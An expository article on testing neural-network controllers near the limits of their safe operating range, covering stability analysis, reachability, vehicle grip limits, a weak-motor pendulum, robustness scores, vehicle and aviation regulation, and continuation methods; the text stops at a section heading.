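# Testing learned controllers at the limits of their safe operating range

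## Learned controllers, stability and the operating envelope

A controller is a device or program that measures a physical system and acts on it to keep its behaviour near some target. Examples include a thermostat and the software that holds a drone level in wind. Traditionally, an engineer derives the control law from equations describing the system. For a learned controller, a computer instead adjusts the parameters of a flexible function, usually a neural network, until the system behaves well by some numerical score. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists drone racing and four-legged walking among the tasks to which such training has been applied. Testing a learned controller at its limits means looking for the conditions in which it loses control, such as a gust slightly too strong, a bend taken slightly too fast or a wing flying slightly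 too slowly.

Balancing a broom upright on an open palm is a standard exercise in control engineering. The broom is the plant, the physical system being controlled. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with the hand's subsequent movements, determine how it will move. Here, those numbers are the broom's tilt from vertical and how fast that tilt is changing. The person is the controller, moving their hand in response to what they see. The broom and the person, each acting on the other, form the closed loop.

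A plant and controller connected in a closed loop have properties that neither has alone. Feedback can hold up a broom that would otherwise fall, and badly chosen feedback can make a plant oscillate that would otherwise stay at rest. Inspecting a neural network by itself therefore reveals very little about whether it is safe to use. The plant follows $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$, where $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, $u_k$ the command and $w_k$ the disturbance. The controller is a function $u_k = \pi(x_k, r_k)$ of the state and a reference $r_k$, such as a desired speed. The machine-learning literature calls $\pi$ a policy.

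### How training produces a controller

In reinforcement learning the network begins by acting more or less at random. A simulator, or occasionally the real machine, runs the closed loop for a while (an episode), and a reward function written by the designer scores every step. The training algorithm then changes the network's weights $\phi$ so as to raise the expected total

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(x_k, u_k)\right],$$

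where the discount factor $\gamma$, below one, makes later rewards count for less. Policy-gradient methods estimate from recorded episodes how $J$ changes with each weight and take a small step uphill, then repeat. They need no equations for the plant. Actor-critic methods add a second network that estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, which steadies the updates.

To balance a pole hinged on a motorised cart, Schoellig and colleagues use a reward that multiplies three terms, which favour an upright pole, a cart near the middle of its track and slow rotation. A reward like this gives bad behaviour a low score but does not rule it out. Their overview of methods therefore lists the closed-loop guarantees of reinforcement learning without a plant model as "none intrinsic".

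Imitation learning trains a controller from an expert's behaviour. In behaviour cloning, its simplest form, the designer records pairs of states and expert commands and fits a network to reproduce the command from the state. The expert may be a human operator or a program too slow to use directly, such as model predictive control, which solves an optimisation problem at every time step. In the latter case, the network serves as a fast approximation. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from the expert's behaviour and trains on that. With any fixed set of recordings, a small copying error moves the plant into a state slightly unlike the recorded ones, where the next error may be larger. A good expert is rarely in a bad position, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one.

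### Equilibrium, stability and the region of attraction

An equilibrium is a state in which the closed loop stays unless something disturbs it, such as the broom standing upright and motionless. For a vehicle, the term also covers steady motions. In a constant turn, the car's position keeps changing, but the quantities that matter for control, which are its speed, sideways drift and rate of rotation, stay constant.

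An equilibrium is stable if the state stays within any chosen distance of it, however small, provided the state starts close enough. It is asymptotically stable if the state also converges to it over time. Engineers who call a loop "stable" without qualification usually mean asymptotically stable.

The standard test replaces the plant and controller by their straight-line approximations at the equilibrium. For the broom, let $\theta$ be the tilt and $u$ the hand's acceleration towards the side on which the broom leans, as a fraction of gravity. With a suitable unit of time (about 0.3 seconds for a uniform stick 1.4 metres long) and no friction, the motion obeys

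$$\ddot\theta = \sin\theta - u\cos\theta .$$

Take the control law $u = k_1\theta + k_2\dot\theta$, which moves the hand faster the further the broom leans and the faster it is falling. Near upright, $\sin\theta$ is close to $\theta$ and $\cos\theta$ is close to 1, so the closed loop becomes $\ddot\theta = -(k_1 - 1)\theta - k_2\dot\theta$. Its eigenvalues, the growth rates of its natural motions, are the roots of

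$$s^2 + k_2 s + (k_1 - 1) = 0 .$$

With the hand still, the roots are $+1$ and $-1$, and the positive root makes a small tilt grow by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time. With $k_1 = k_2 = 2$, both roots equal $-1$ and small tilts die away. In general, both roots have negative real parts exactly when $k_1 > 1$, which means the hand's correction for tilt is stronger than the effect of gravity, and $k_2 > 0$, which means the hand damps the motion.

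The same recipe works for any smooth closed loop. Writing the plant as $\dot x = f(x,u)$ with $u = \pi(x)$, the matrix to examine is

$$A = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x},$$

evaluated at the equilibrium. If every eigenvalue of $A$ has a negative real part, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable; if any has a positive real part, it is unstable; an eigenvalue with zero real part and none positive leaves the question open. For a controller that updates its command at discrete steps, the condition becomes that every eigenvalue of the step-to-step matrix has magnitude below one. A neural network poses no special difficulty here, because the software that trains it can also compute $\partial\pi/\partial x$. (Networks built from straight-line pieces have kinks, and an equilibrium that sits on a kink has no single slope to use.)

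Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, a companion page to a control textbook, limits the test's result for a nonlinear system to a local neighbourhood of the equilibrium. The size of that neighbourhood is a separate question, and usually the one that matters when testing at the limits. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to the intended equilibrium.

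Suppose the hand can accelerate at no more than half of gravity, so that $u$ cannot exceed 0.5. A broom at rest at tilt $\theta$ then starts back towards vertical only if $\sin\theta < 0.5\cos\theta$, that is, at tilts below about 27 degrees. From any larger tilt it falls, whatever the control law. In the small-angle approximation, a moving broom is recoverable only while $|\theta + \dot\theta| < 0.5$, so one that leans by just 10 degrees but is swinging outwards at roughly 60 degrees per second cannot be recovered. The eigenvalues do not depend on the 0.5 limit, so a loop with excellent eigenvalues can have a small region of attraction. Raising $k_1$ and $k_2$ improves the eigenvalues but does not change the 27-degree limit.

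Disturbances complicate the picture, since a real plant rarely gets to settle in peace. The usual extension is input-to-state stability, which requires that

$$\|x_k - \bar x\| \le \beta(\|x_0 - \bar x\|, k) + \gamma\!\left(\sup_{j<k}\|w_j\|\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is a term that fades with time, so the effect of a bad start wears off. The term $\gamma$ (now a function, not the discount factor) grows with the largest disturbance so far, so harder pushes allow larger deviations. The broom with a limited hand can satisfy this only for modest starts and pushes. A hard enough push carries it out of the region of attraction, and it will not recover even if the pushing stops.

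### The safe set and the operating envelope

The safe set contains the states that violate no safety requirement: the car is on the road, the arm is clear of the operator, the motor is below its temperature limit. A system can leave the safe set on its way back to equilibrium, even though its state never leaves the region of attraction. When someone balances a broom on their hand, for example, the hand can hit a wall before the broom returns to vertical.

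The term "safe set" can refer to quite different regions in different papers. Schoellig and colleagues use "constraint set" for the states that break no rule at the moment, and call a set safe only if the control loop can also stay within the rules from then on. This requires forward invariance, which means that every trajectory that starts in the set remains in it. A car heading for a wall at motorway speed from one metre away is in the constraint set but not in a safe set, because it has not yet hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (2018) ties safety to recovery and treats a region of attraction as the set in which a system may safely explore while it learns.

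The operating envelope is the set of states, commands and conditions in which somebody has decided that the system may operate. Aviation supplied the word. A wing's lift grows with its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, up to a critical angle, beyond which the flow separates and the wing stalls. In level flight lift has to equal weight $W$, so the lowest speed at which the aircraft can hold its height is

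$$V_{\text{stall}} = \sqrt{\frac{2W}{\rho\, S\, C_{\max}}},$$

with $\rho$ the air density, $S$ the wing area and $C_{\max}$ the lift coefficient at the critical angle. A steady turn banked at 60 degrees needs twice the lift and so raises the stalling speed by about 41 per cent. At the fast end, structural loads and the onset of shock waves set the limit, and at high altitude the slow and fast limits draw together until only a narrow band of speeds remains. The envelope is thus a curved shape in several variables, and an aircraft can leave it by turning while its speed stays constant.

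For a car the corresponding limit is the grip of the tyres. To a first approximation, the braking or driving force $F_x$ and the cornering force $F_y$ of a tyre obey

$$\sqrt{F_x^2 + F_y^2} \le \mu F_z ,$$

where $F_z$ is the load on the tyre and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. A tyre at full braking has nothing left for steering. If all the grip goes into cornering, the fastest steady speed on a bend of radius $R$ is $\sqrt{\mu g R}$. For a 50-metre bend that gives about 76 kilometres per hour with $\mu = 0.9$ and about 56 with $\mu = 0.5$, which is why an envelope has to name the road surface as well as the speed. Real tyres complicate the formula somewhat, since $\mu$ itself falls as the load rises.

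Whoever sets an operating envelope may include states from which the closed loop cannot recover. For example, an envelope that permits tilts of up to 30 degrees for the broom above extends beyond the region of attraction. Much of the reason for testing at the edge of the envelope is to find such states before users do.

### Why the edge needs its own tests

Actuators saturate near the edge of the operating envelope, which never happens in ordinary operation. Once the hand is at full acceleration, more tilt produces no more response, so the term $\partial\pi/\partial x$ in the matrix $A$ is zero and nearby motions drift apart as if there were no controller. With $k_1 = 2$ and an acceleration limit of 0.5, a broom at rest reaches this point at a tilt of 14 degrees, well below the 27 degrees up to which recovery is possible.

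The plant also responds differently near the limits of the envelope. Ailerons lose much of their effect close to the stall. The cornering force of a typical road tyre peaks when the tyre points about 6 to 10 degrees away from its direction of travel, and where the force falls off beyond the peak, more steering gives less cornering. A network that learned to steer harder whenever the car runs wide would then make the car run wider, even though that rule was correct in all its training conditions.

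Learned controllers get little practice at the edge of their operating range, partly because of how training is set up. In the cart-and-pole task above, the episode ends when the cart leaves its permitted stretch of track, so the network never experiences what lies outside. As the network improves, it also spends more of its training near the equilibrium. Its performance elsewhere depends on extrapolation, and Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, warn that data-based systems degrade rapidly outside their training conditions. They add that physical systems can be expected to show some mismatch with those conditions anyway, because of sensor noise, production tolerances and recalibration.

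More training in simulation helps only as far as the simulator is accurate, and simulators tend to be least accurate at the edge of the operating envelope. Separated airflow and sliding rubber are hard to model, and measurements of them are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. Designers often respond with domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters from episode to episode so that the network cannot rely on any single set. According to Schoellig and colleagues, this makes up for part of the mismatch between simulator and reality but reduces performance by an amount that is difficult to predict.

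Finally, $J$ is an expectation, and an average score over ordinary episodes can hide rare failures. Safe reinforcement learning can have the same problem. The common formulation, the constrained Markov decision process, limits the expected total of safety violations, which still allows a severe violation if it is rare enough.

### Testing, verification and run-time protection

Testing means running the closed loop, in simulation or on hardware, and looking for failures. It is called falsification when an algorithm chooses the starting states and disturbances to cause a failure. One reproducible failure proves that the system under test can fail, although a failure in simulation proves this only for the simulated system. A thousand runs without failure are much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because the range of states is continuous and some states between the samples always remain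 untested.

Verification is an attempt to prove that no failure exists in a stated region, under a stated model of the plant and its disturbances. The proof often takes the form of a certificate, a function whose properties a computer can check. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes training the certificate alongside the controller. A proof covers every state in its region, including those that tests would miss, but it applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model does. If the model has the wrong tyre curve, the car may leave the road even though the proof is valid.

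Run-time protection intervenes during operation. Fly-by-wire airliners have long used a form of it to stop the pilot's commands from taking the aircraft past its structural and aerodynamic limits. The equivalent for learned controllers is a safety filter, a separate program that checks each command and changes it if necessary. A predictive safety filter, for instance, uses a plant model to search for a backup plan that begins with the proposed command, breaks no constraint and ends in a small region where a simple controller is known to be safe. If such a plan exists, the filter passes the command unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the nearest command that has such a plan. The safety guarantee again depends on the model, and the search has to finish within one time step.

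In practice people combine these activities, which can make them hard to tell apart. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) describes earlier work that trains a network together with a falsifier and ends with a verified region of attraction. The region is verified only if the falsifier's search is exhaustive, since a sampled search that finds no counterexample is a passed test rather than a proof. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) runs verification on a learned safety filter after training and uses any counterexamples to train it further.

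A controller with a filter still needs testing at the limits of its operating range, because the filter intervenes mostly there, where its model is least reliable. Once it intervenes, the closed loop consists of the plant, controller and filter, so testers need to run them together. It is also worth running the controller without the filter, at least in simulation, to find out how much of the apparent safety comes from the filter.

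## Deciding which limit to test

A log of failed test runs does not separate faults in the controller from demands that no controller could meet. In the broom example, the weak hand can recover the broom from rest only below about 27 degrees, so the controller is at fault for a fall from 20 degrees but not for one from 29. A tester who files both runs as bugs will spend time trying to fix the 29-degree fall, which only a stronger hand can prevent.

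It helps to distinguish three limits. The plant's limit encloses the states from which at least one possible controller could meet the safety requirement. The controller's limit encloses the states from which the controller under test meets it. The declared limit is the edge of the operating envelope that a person has written down. If the requirement and disturbances are the same for both, the controller's limit lies inside the plant's limit. The declared limit can lie anywhere because it has no physical connection to the other two.

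Each combination leads to a different test question:

| Inside the declared envelope? | Could any controller cope? | Does this controller cope? | What to find out there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | How much margin remains |
| Yes | Yes | No | What is wrong with the controller, and whether more training removes it |
| Yes | No | No | Whether to narrow the envelope or change the hardware |
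| No | Yes | Yes | How much reserve there is if a disturbance carries the plant outside |
| No | Yes | No | How quickly control is lost after leaving the envelope |

Most falsification targets failures in the second row. A search that can start from any permitted state tends to find failures in the third row instead, because states that defeat every controller are the easiest to find. It therefore helps to estimate the plant's limit first, even roughly.

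Envelopes often reach into the third row by accident because people tend to write them as lists of separate ranges. Suppose an operator declares speeds up to 70 kilometres per hour, bends of 50 metres radius or more, and road friction of 0.5 or more. At a friction of 0.5, a vehicle can take a 50-metre bend at only about 56 kilometres per hour, so the declared envelope includes a combination of speed, bend and friction well beyond what the tyres can do. Testing one range at a time, with the others at comfortable values, would not reveal this.

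### Computing what the plant can survive

The most direct method starts with the whole safe set and throws away states that cannot be kept in it. Let $S_0$ be the safe set, and let

$$S_{i+1} = \{x \in S_i : \text{some } u \text{ gives } f(x,u,w) \in S_i \text{ for every permitted } w\}.$$

The first pass removes states from which the plant leaves the safe set at the next step whatever the command. The second removes states from which every command risks reaching a state that the first removed, and later passes continue in the same way. An early pass removes the state of a car one metre from a wall at motorway speed. If the set stops shrinking, it is the largest set of states from which some control can keep the plant safe. Mathematicians call this set the viability kernel when there are no disturbances. Stopping early gives a set that is too large, because $S_i$ contains every state from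 which the plant can stay safe for $i$ more steps, including some from which it can't stay safe much longer.

Backward reachability reaches the same boundary from the other side. It starts from the failures and works back to the states from which failure has become unavoidable. Let $\ell(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest failure, counted as negative inside the failure region. Set $V_0 = \ell$ and repeat

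$$V_{i+1}(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u \min_w V_i\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}.$$

$V_i(x)$ is then the closest the plant will come to failure over the next $i$ steps if the best controller faces the worst disturbance. If the value is negative, even the best controller can't prevent failure under that disturbance. States with values of 0.01 and 3 are both recoverable, but the first requires much more caution. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

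Both methods usually run on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum, which has two state variables, needs 10,000 points. A vehicle model with six needs $10^{12}$, so a single copy of $V$ at four bytes per point fills four terabytes. Every pass must also evaluate all the commands and disturbances at every point. A drone modelled as a rigid body has twelve state variables and would need $10^{24}$ points. In practice, grids become unusable at around five or six variables.

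Testers can get around this problem in three ways, each with a drawback. They can use a plant model with fewer variables, but the resulting limit is for the simplified plant. They can replace the grid with a neural network, as in *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters*, but the network's values need checking before use. They can also check one starting state at a time by searching for a sequence of commands that keeps the plant safe from that state. The computation needed for this search grows much more slowly with dimension. If the search succeeds, the state lies within the plant's limit, at least in the model and for the disturbances tried. If it fails, the state may still lie within the limit, because a better search might have succeeded.

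### Acceleration-limit diagrams for cars

Vehicle engineers often settle for the narrower question of which combinations of cornering with braking or accelerating a car can sustain at a given speed. They plot the answer as a g-g diagram, with sideways acceleration on one axis and forward acceleration on the other, both in multiples of gravity. The boundary of the plotted region is the car's limit at that speed.

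Veneri and Massaro (2019), in *A free-trajectory quasi-steady-state optimal-control method*, compute such diagrams for a 415-kilowatt race car. They fix a speed and a direction in the diagram, such as equal parts braking and cornering. An optimiser then adjusts the steering angle, the sideways velocity, and the load and slip of each tyre to find the largest total acceleration in that direction that satisfies the car's steady balance of forces and moments. They repeat this for 90 directions at each of five speeds between 20 and 90 metres per second. Pure braking and pure cornering are easy to solve, but combinations of the two are harder, so they move round the diagram in steps, normally using each solution as the first guess for the next.

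At low speed, the tyres set the whole boundary. At high speed, engine power limits forward acceleration and air resistance adds to braking. On a motorcycle, the front wheel can lift under power and the rear wheel under braking, so the diagram's boundary dips inward near straight-line riding.

A tester can use the diagram to grade a manoeuvre before any controller attempts it, by dividing the acceleration it needs by the largest the car can sustain in the same direction. On a bend with a 50-metre radius and a friction coefficient of 0.9, a steady 70 kilometres per hour uses about 86 per cent of the available grip, which makes it a demanding but fair test. A steady 80 kilometres per hour would need 112 per cent, so every controller will run wide.

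The diagram avoids the exponential growth in computation because it covers accelerations rather than full states. Veneri and Massaro point out that a more detailed vehicle model does not complicate the lap-time problem they then solve, since the diagram already accounts for the detail. More detail makes each of the 450 problems harder, but only more operating conditions increase their number. For example, five levels of friction and three of cargo would bring the total to 6,750. The friction levels are hard to leave out because when Veneri and Massaro halved the tyres' friction coefficients, the best lap of their test circuit went from 75.5 to 102.7 seconds, and the fastest line into the first corner moved four metres towards the outside of the track.

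The diagram also describes the car's limits less completely than the viability kernel does. It gives the accelerations a car can hold, but not how long the car takes to move between them, so a rapid left-right swerve can fail even though every point along it lies inside the boundary. The lap model that Veneri and Massaro build on the diagram treats both accelerations as direct commands, with no such delay. They also cap the tyre slips at the values that give peak force, to exclude skids and power slides. A learned controller has no such cap unless its designer adds one, so it may drive the car into steady slides that such a diagram leaves out.

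### A pendulum with a weak motor

For a small enough plant, the limit can be worked out with a pen. The pendulum task in Gymnasium, a library of practice problems for reinforcement learning from the Farama Foundation, is a good case. A motor at the pivot has to bring a rod upright and hold it there. The documentation of the older Gym library restricts the torque $u$ to between −2 and 2 newton-metres. With gravity rounded to 10, a one-metre rod and a mass of one kilogram, the equation of motion in prt-rl's *prt rl.model based.models.dynamics.pendulum*, a reference page for another open-source library, becomes

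$$\ddot\theta = 15\sin\theta + 3u, \qquad |u| \le 2,$$

where $\theta = 0$ is upright.

To hold the rod still at a tilt, the motor has to cancel gravity, so that $15\sin\theta = 3|u|$. At full torque this gives $\sin\theta = 6/15 = 0.4$, or $\theta^* = \arcsin 0.4 \approx 0.41$ radians, about 24 degrees. From rest at any larger tilt the rod accelerates away from upright even with the motor at full power. (The motor can also hold the rod within 0.41 radians of hanging straight down, where gravity is weak again, but nowhere in between.)

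Now suppose the rod is upright and something pushes it, giving it a speed $\omega_0$. Multiplying the equation of motion by $\dot\theta$ turns it into a statement about energy. While the rod moves outwards,

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\left(\tfrac12\dot\theta^2\right) = 15\sin\theta + 3u \;\ge\; 15\sin\theta - 6,$$

with equality when the motor opposes the motion at full torque. No controller can remove energy faster than that. Adding up from upright to a tilt $\theta$ gives

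$$\tfrac12\dot\theta^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\omega_0^2 + 15(1-\cos\theta) - 6\theta .$$

The rod can stop only at a tilt where the right-hand side has fallen to zero. That side decreases as long as $15\sin\theta < 6$, which means up to $\theta^*$, and then increases, because beyond $\theta^*$ gravity adds energy faster than the motor removes it. If the rod has not stopped by $\theta^*$, it will not stop on that side. The most energy the motor can take out by then is

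$$6(0.4115) - 15(1 - 0.9165) \approx 2.469 - 1.252 = 1.217 ,$$

so the rod is catchable only if $\tfrac12\omega_0^2 \le 1.217$, that is, if $\omega_0$ is at most about 1.56 radians per second. After a harder push, it has to fall through the bottom and come up the other side before any controller can balance it.

The same sum from another starting tilt $\theta_0$ gives the greatest outward speed that the motor can stop:

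$$\omega_{\max}(\theta_0) = \sqrt{2\big[\,6(\theta^* - \theta_0) - 15(\cos\theta_0 - \cos\theta^*)\,\big]} .$$

At a tilt of 0.2 radians, the limiting speed falls to 0.79 radians per second. This curve and its mirror image for the opposite direction enclose every state from which the rod can be caught without swinging round, so the grid calculation is unnecessary. Each controller, even one with a single neuron, has its own limit somewhere within these curves.

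Training on this task gives the network little experience near the curve. In the Farama Foundation's version, each episode starts at a random angle anywhere on the circle, with a speed of at most 1 radian per second. By the formula above, only about 13 per cent of those starts can be caught directly, and the ones near upright are all well below the limit of 1.56. The network experiences faster motion near upright only at the end of a swing.

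The score does not mark the limit either, because it subtracts a penalty at each step for tilt, speed and torque. A controller that drops the rod and swings it back up loses some points but has not failed. If the only requirement is to end upright, every state is within the plant's limit in this task, since even this weak motor can raise a hanging rod by swinging it back and forth. If the rod must never tilt past horizontal, the limit is close to the curve.

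The limit also depends on the simulator. The value of 1.56 assumes continuous time. With steps of 0.05 seconds, prt-rl's default, the limit depends on how the code updates the state. If the code updates the speed first and then uses the new speed to update the angle, the limit for a rod that starts upright is about 1.7. If a controller catches a push of 1.65 in such a simulator, the result reflects the time step as much as the controller.

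### Turning a requirement into a margin

A computer searching for failures needs a score that shows how close each passing run came to failing, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't provide. Signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, has a rule for computing such a score, called the robustness. The robustness is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if the run violated it, and its size measures by how much.

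The rule starts with the simplest conditions and combines their values. A condition such as $|\theta| \le 0.4$ has the robustness $0.4 - |\theta|$ at each instant. "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. "Always", written $\mathbf{G}$, takes the smallest value over a time interval, because a single violation breaks the requirement. "Eventually", written $\mathbf{F}$, takes the largest, because the condition only has to hold once.

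Suppose that after a push, the pendulum has to stay within 0.4 radians of upright for five seconds, and at some point in the first three seconds has to begin a two-second period within 0.05 radians. In the notation this is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,5]}(|\theta| \le 0.4)\ \wedge\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,\mathbf{G}_{[0,2]}(|\theta| \le 0.05),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Its robustness is

$$\rho = \min\Big\{\min_{0\le t\le5}\big(0.4-|\theta(t)|\big),\ \max_{0\le t\le3}\ \min_{t\le s\le t+2}\big(0.05-|\theta(s)|\big)\Big\}.$$

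A run that peaks at 0.25 radians and settles to within 0.03 scores 0.15 on the first part and 0.02 on the second, so $\rho = 0.02$. Any other run whose tilt differs from this one's by less than 0.02 radians at every instant also passes.

However, this margin would misdirect a search. Suppose a harder push makes the rod peak at 0.37 radians and again settle to within 0.03. The rod came within 0.03 radians of the tilt limit, yet $\rho$ is still 0.02, because the settling condition has smaller numbers and sets $\rho$ in both runs. Both pushes get the same score, so the score doesn't guide the search toward harder pushes. Dividing each condition by its own threshold fixes this. The gentle run then scores 0.375 and the hard run 0.075, although $\rho$ is no longer a distance in radians.

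A run that ends too soon can miss a failure that is already certain. No controller can recover from a push of 1.57 radians per second, which is just beyond the limit, but with the motor braking fully the rod has tilted by only about 0.35 radians after half a second, so a half-second test would pass the tilt condition by a wide margin.

The margin can also change too abruptly to guide a search. Under full braking, a push of 1.0 radians per second tilts the rod by 0.09 radians, a push of 1.5 by 0.30, and a push of 1.55 by 0.36. A push of 1.57 makes it fall. Extrapolating from the gentle pushes would place the limit much too high. Where the plant's limit is known, the difference between the push and the largest catchable push is a better guide to how close the limit is, since it shrinks evenly as the push grows.

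Even a well-scaled margin is lowest for the most violent tests, so a search over pushes up to 3 radians per second will probably finish near 3, where every controller drops the rod. To look for faults in the controller, the tester has to keep the search within the plant's limit, for example by requiring $V(x) \ge 0$ at the start. The search then returns the worst failure that a better controller could have avoided.

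### What regulators require of the declared limit

Road-vehicle regulators call the declared limit the operational design domain (ODD). The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, defines it as the conditions in which a feature of an automated driving system is designed to operate. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. One part, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet final. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

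The rules require manufacturers to describe the domain and to justify their testing of it in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft of the companion global regulation, adds that manufacturers must monitor vehicles in service and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes Regulation 185 as requiring the manufacturer to explain how its choice of scenarios gives "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and to name the metrics and targets behind that judgement. Assessors then look at simulation, track and road tests together. Foretellix says the evidence has to include conditions at and beyond the boundaries, and that mileage alone does not count. It sells software for measuring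 coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading.

Manufacturers still largely decide how close to the boundary is close enough. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. This approach suits a technology whose limits differ between designs, but it also lets a manufacturer that picks a badly scaled margin meet its own target and still miss the failures.

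Parts of the text are already under review. A British paper of 30 September 2026, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, lists places where Regulation 185 has a requirement without a matching assessment, or the reverse. Two days later Japan proposed examining whether systems that use a single AI model for the whole driving task need separate requirements, citing poor reproducibility and the difficulty of tracing causes after an accident. The US road safety regulator opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 about updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on system capabilities and verification.

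The behaviour required at the edge of the domain depends on the driver's role. Under UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, systems also have boundaries, but the driver remains responsible throughout. An automated system has to manage every situation reasonably expected within its domain without a driver's help, so its tests need to include the approach to the boundary and the fallback manoeuvre there.

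Aviation has tested its declared boundaries for much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rules for large aeroplanes require manufacturers to demonstrate stalls in straight flight and in 30-degree banked turns, with power on and off. Rules for learned components are newer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened its first consultation on AI in November 2025. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. A draft of EASA's concept paper on AI extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations where the human user may be absent.

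EASA's guidance gives an aircraft system an operational domain, such as the winds and weights in which it may fly. The learned component inside it needs an operational design domain, stated in terms that its developers can train and test against. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA offers only limited guidance on translating the first into the second. For a flight controller, a permitted crosswind must be translated into a range of sideslip angles, roll rates and actuator positions, and that range depends on how the controller reacts to the wind.

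## Tracing steady states towards the limit by continuation

In a steady crosswind, an aircraft and its controller settle at a particular sideslip angle and particular rudder and aileron positions. A slightly stronger wind changes these values slightly. At some wind strength, the steady state becomes unstable or ceases to exist. Searching for that strength by running one simulation after another is slow, because simulations take longest to settle close to the limit. Simulations also never settle on unstable states, which matter because they often lie on the edge of the region of attraction.

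Continuation avoids both problems by treating the steady state as the solution of an equation and following that solution in small steps as the wind, speed or load changes. Each step involves solving about as many linear equations as the plant has state variables, so continuation can easily handle the twelve-variable drone, which has too many variables for a grid. However, continuation finds only steady states, not how the plant moves between them.

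### The predictor-corrector algorithm

Let $\lambda$ be the quantity the tester varies, and write the steady-state condition as $F(x,\lambda) = 0$. For a closed loop in continuous time, $F(x,\lambda) = f(x,\pi(x),\lambda)$. With $n$ state variables there are $n$ equations in $n+1$ unknowns, so the solutions normally form a curve. The continuation algorithm uses the combined point $y = (x,\lambda)$ and the $n \times (n+1)$ matrix $J$ of derivatives of $F$ with respect to $y$.

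1. Start from a known equilibrium $y_0$, such as straight driving at constant speed.
2. Find the tangent to the curve, a vector $\tau$ of length one with $J\tau = 0$, and step along it to $y = y_i + \varepsilon\tau$. Of the two possible directions, take the one that continues the previous step.
3. Correct the guess with Newton's method, replacing $y$ by $y - J^{T}(JJ^{T})^{-1}F(y)$ until $F(y)$ is close enough to zero.
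4. If the corrections do not converge, halve $\varepsilon$ and return to step 2. If they do, accept the result as $y_{i+1}$ and carry on from there.

*Optimal control based dynamics exploration of a rigid car* (Rucco, Notarstefano and Hauser, 2011) uses this version and restores the full step length at each new point.

A one-variable example shows why the correction changes $\lambda$ as well as $x$. It comes from Mehra, Kessel and Carroll (1977), in *Global Stability and Control Analysis of Aircraft at High Angles-of-Attack*, a report for the US Navy. With one of its two parameters fixed, the equation is

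$$\dot x = 3x - x^3 - c .$$

At $c = 1.872$ there is an equilibrium at $x = 1.2$. A tangent step of length 0.3 in the direction of rising $c$ leads to $x = 1.019$, $c = 2.111$. The only equilibrium at that value of $c$ is at $x \approx -2.01$, so a method that held $c$ fixed and adjusted only $x$ would either fail or converge to that distant point. The correction in step 3 adjusts both and arrives at $x = 1.006$, $c = 2.000$. The next tangent step gives $x = 0.706$, $c = 2.011$, which the correction moves to $x = 0.833$, $c = 1.921$. The calculation has now passed the bend in the curve, and $c$ has started to fall.

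The bend, at $x = 1$ and $c = 2$, is a fold. Two equilibria approach each other as $c$ rises, merge at the fold and vanish. At that point $\partial F/\partial x$ is zero (in several dimensions, it has no inverse), so Newton's method in $x$ alone fails. The wider matrix $J$ includes the derivative with respect to $c$ and still has full rank, which is enough to compute the tangent and the correction. The natural measure of progress is arclength, the distance travelled along the curve, because it keeps increasing when $c$ turns back. Many programs add the condition $\tau\cdot(y - y_i) = \varepsilon$ so that there are as many equations as unknowns. *Control-based continuation* (2015) calls this the pseudo-arclength equation. With or without this equation, the variables need sensible scaling first, since a distance that mixes radians with metres per second depends on the choice of units.

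If a step is too long, the algorithm can land on a different branch of equilibria that passes nearby. A tester can catch this by repeating the trace with a shorter step. A more serious problem is that some branches do not connect to the starting one, so the algorithm will never reach them. Finding those takes several starting points, such as the end states of simulations that went wrong.

Experimenters can follow a branch of steady states on a physical rig without a model. As *Control-based continuation* describes, they add a feedback controller that holds the rig near the state of interest, then adjust the controller's target until the controller no longer shifts the steady state. This lets them measure unstable states. *Theoretical analysis of a derivative free control based continuation algorithm* (2025) adds an arclength controller to follow a branch through its turning points.

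### Reading the eigenvalues along a branch

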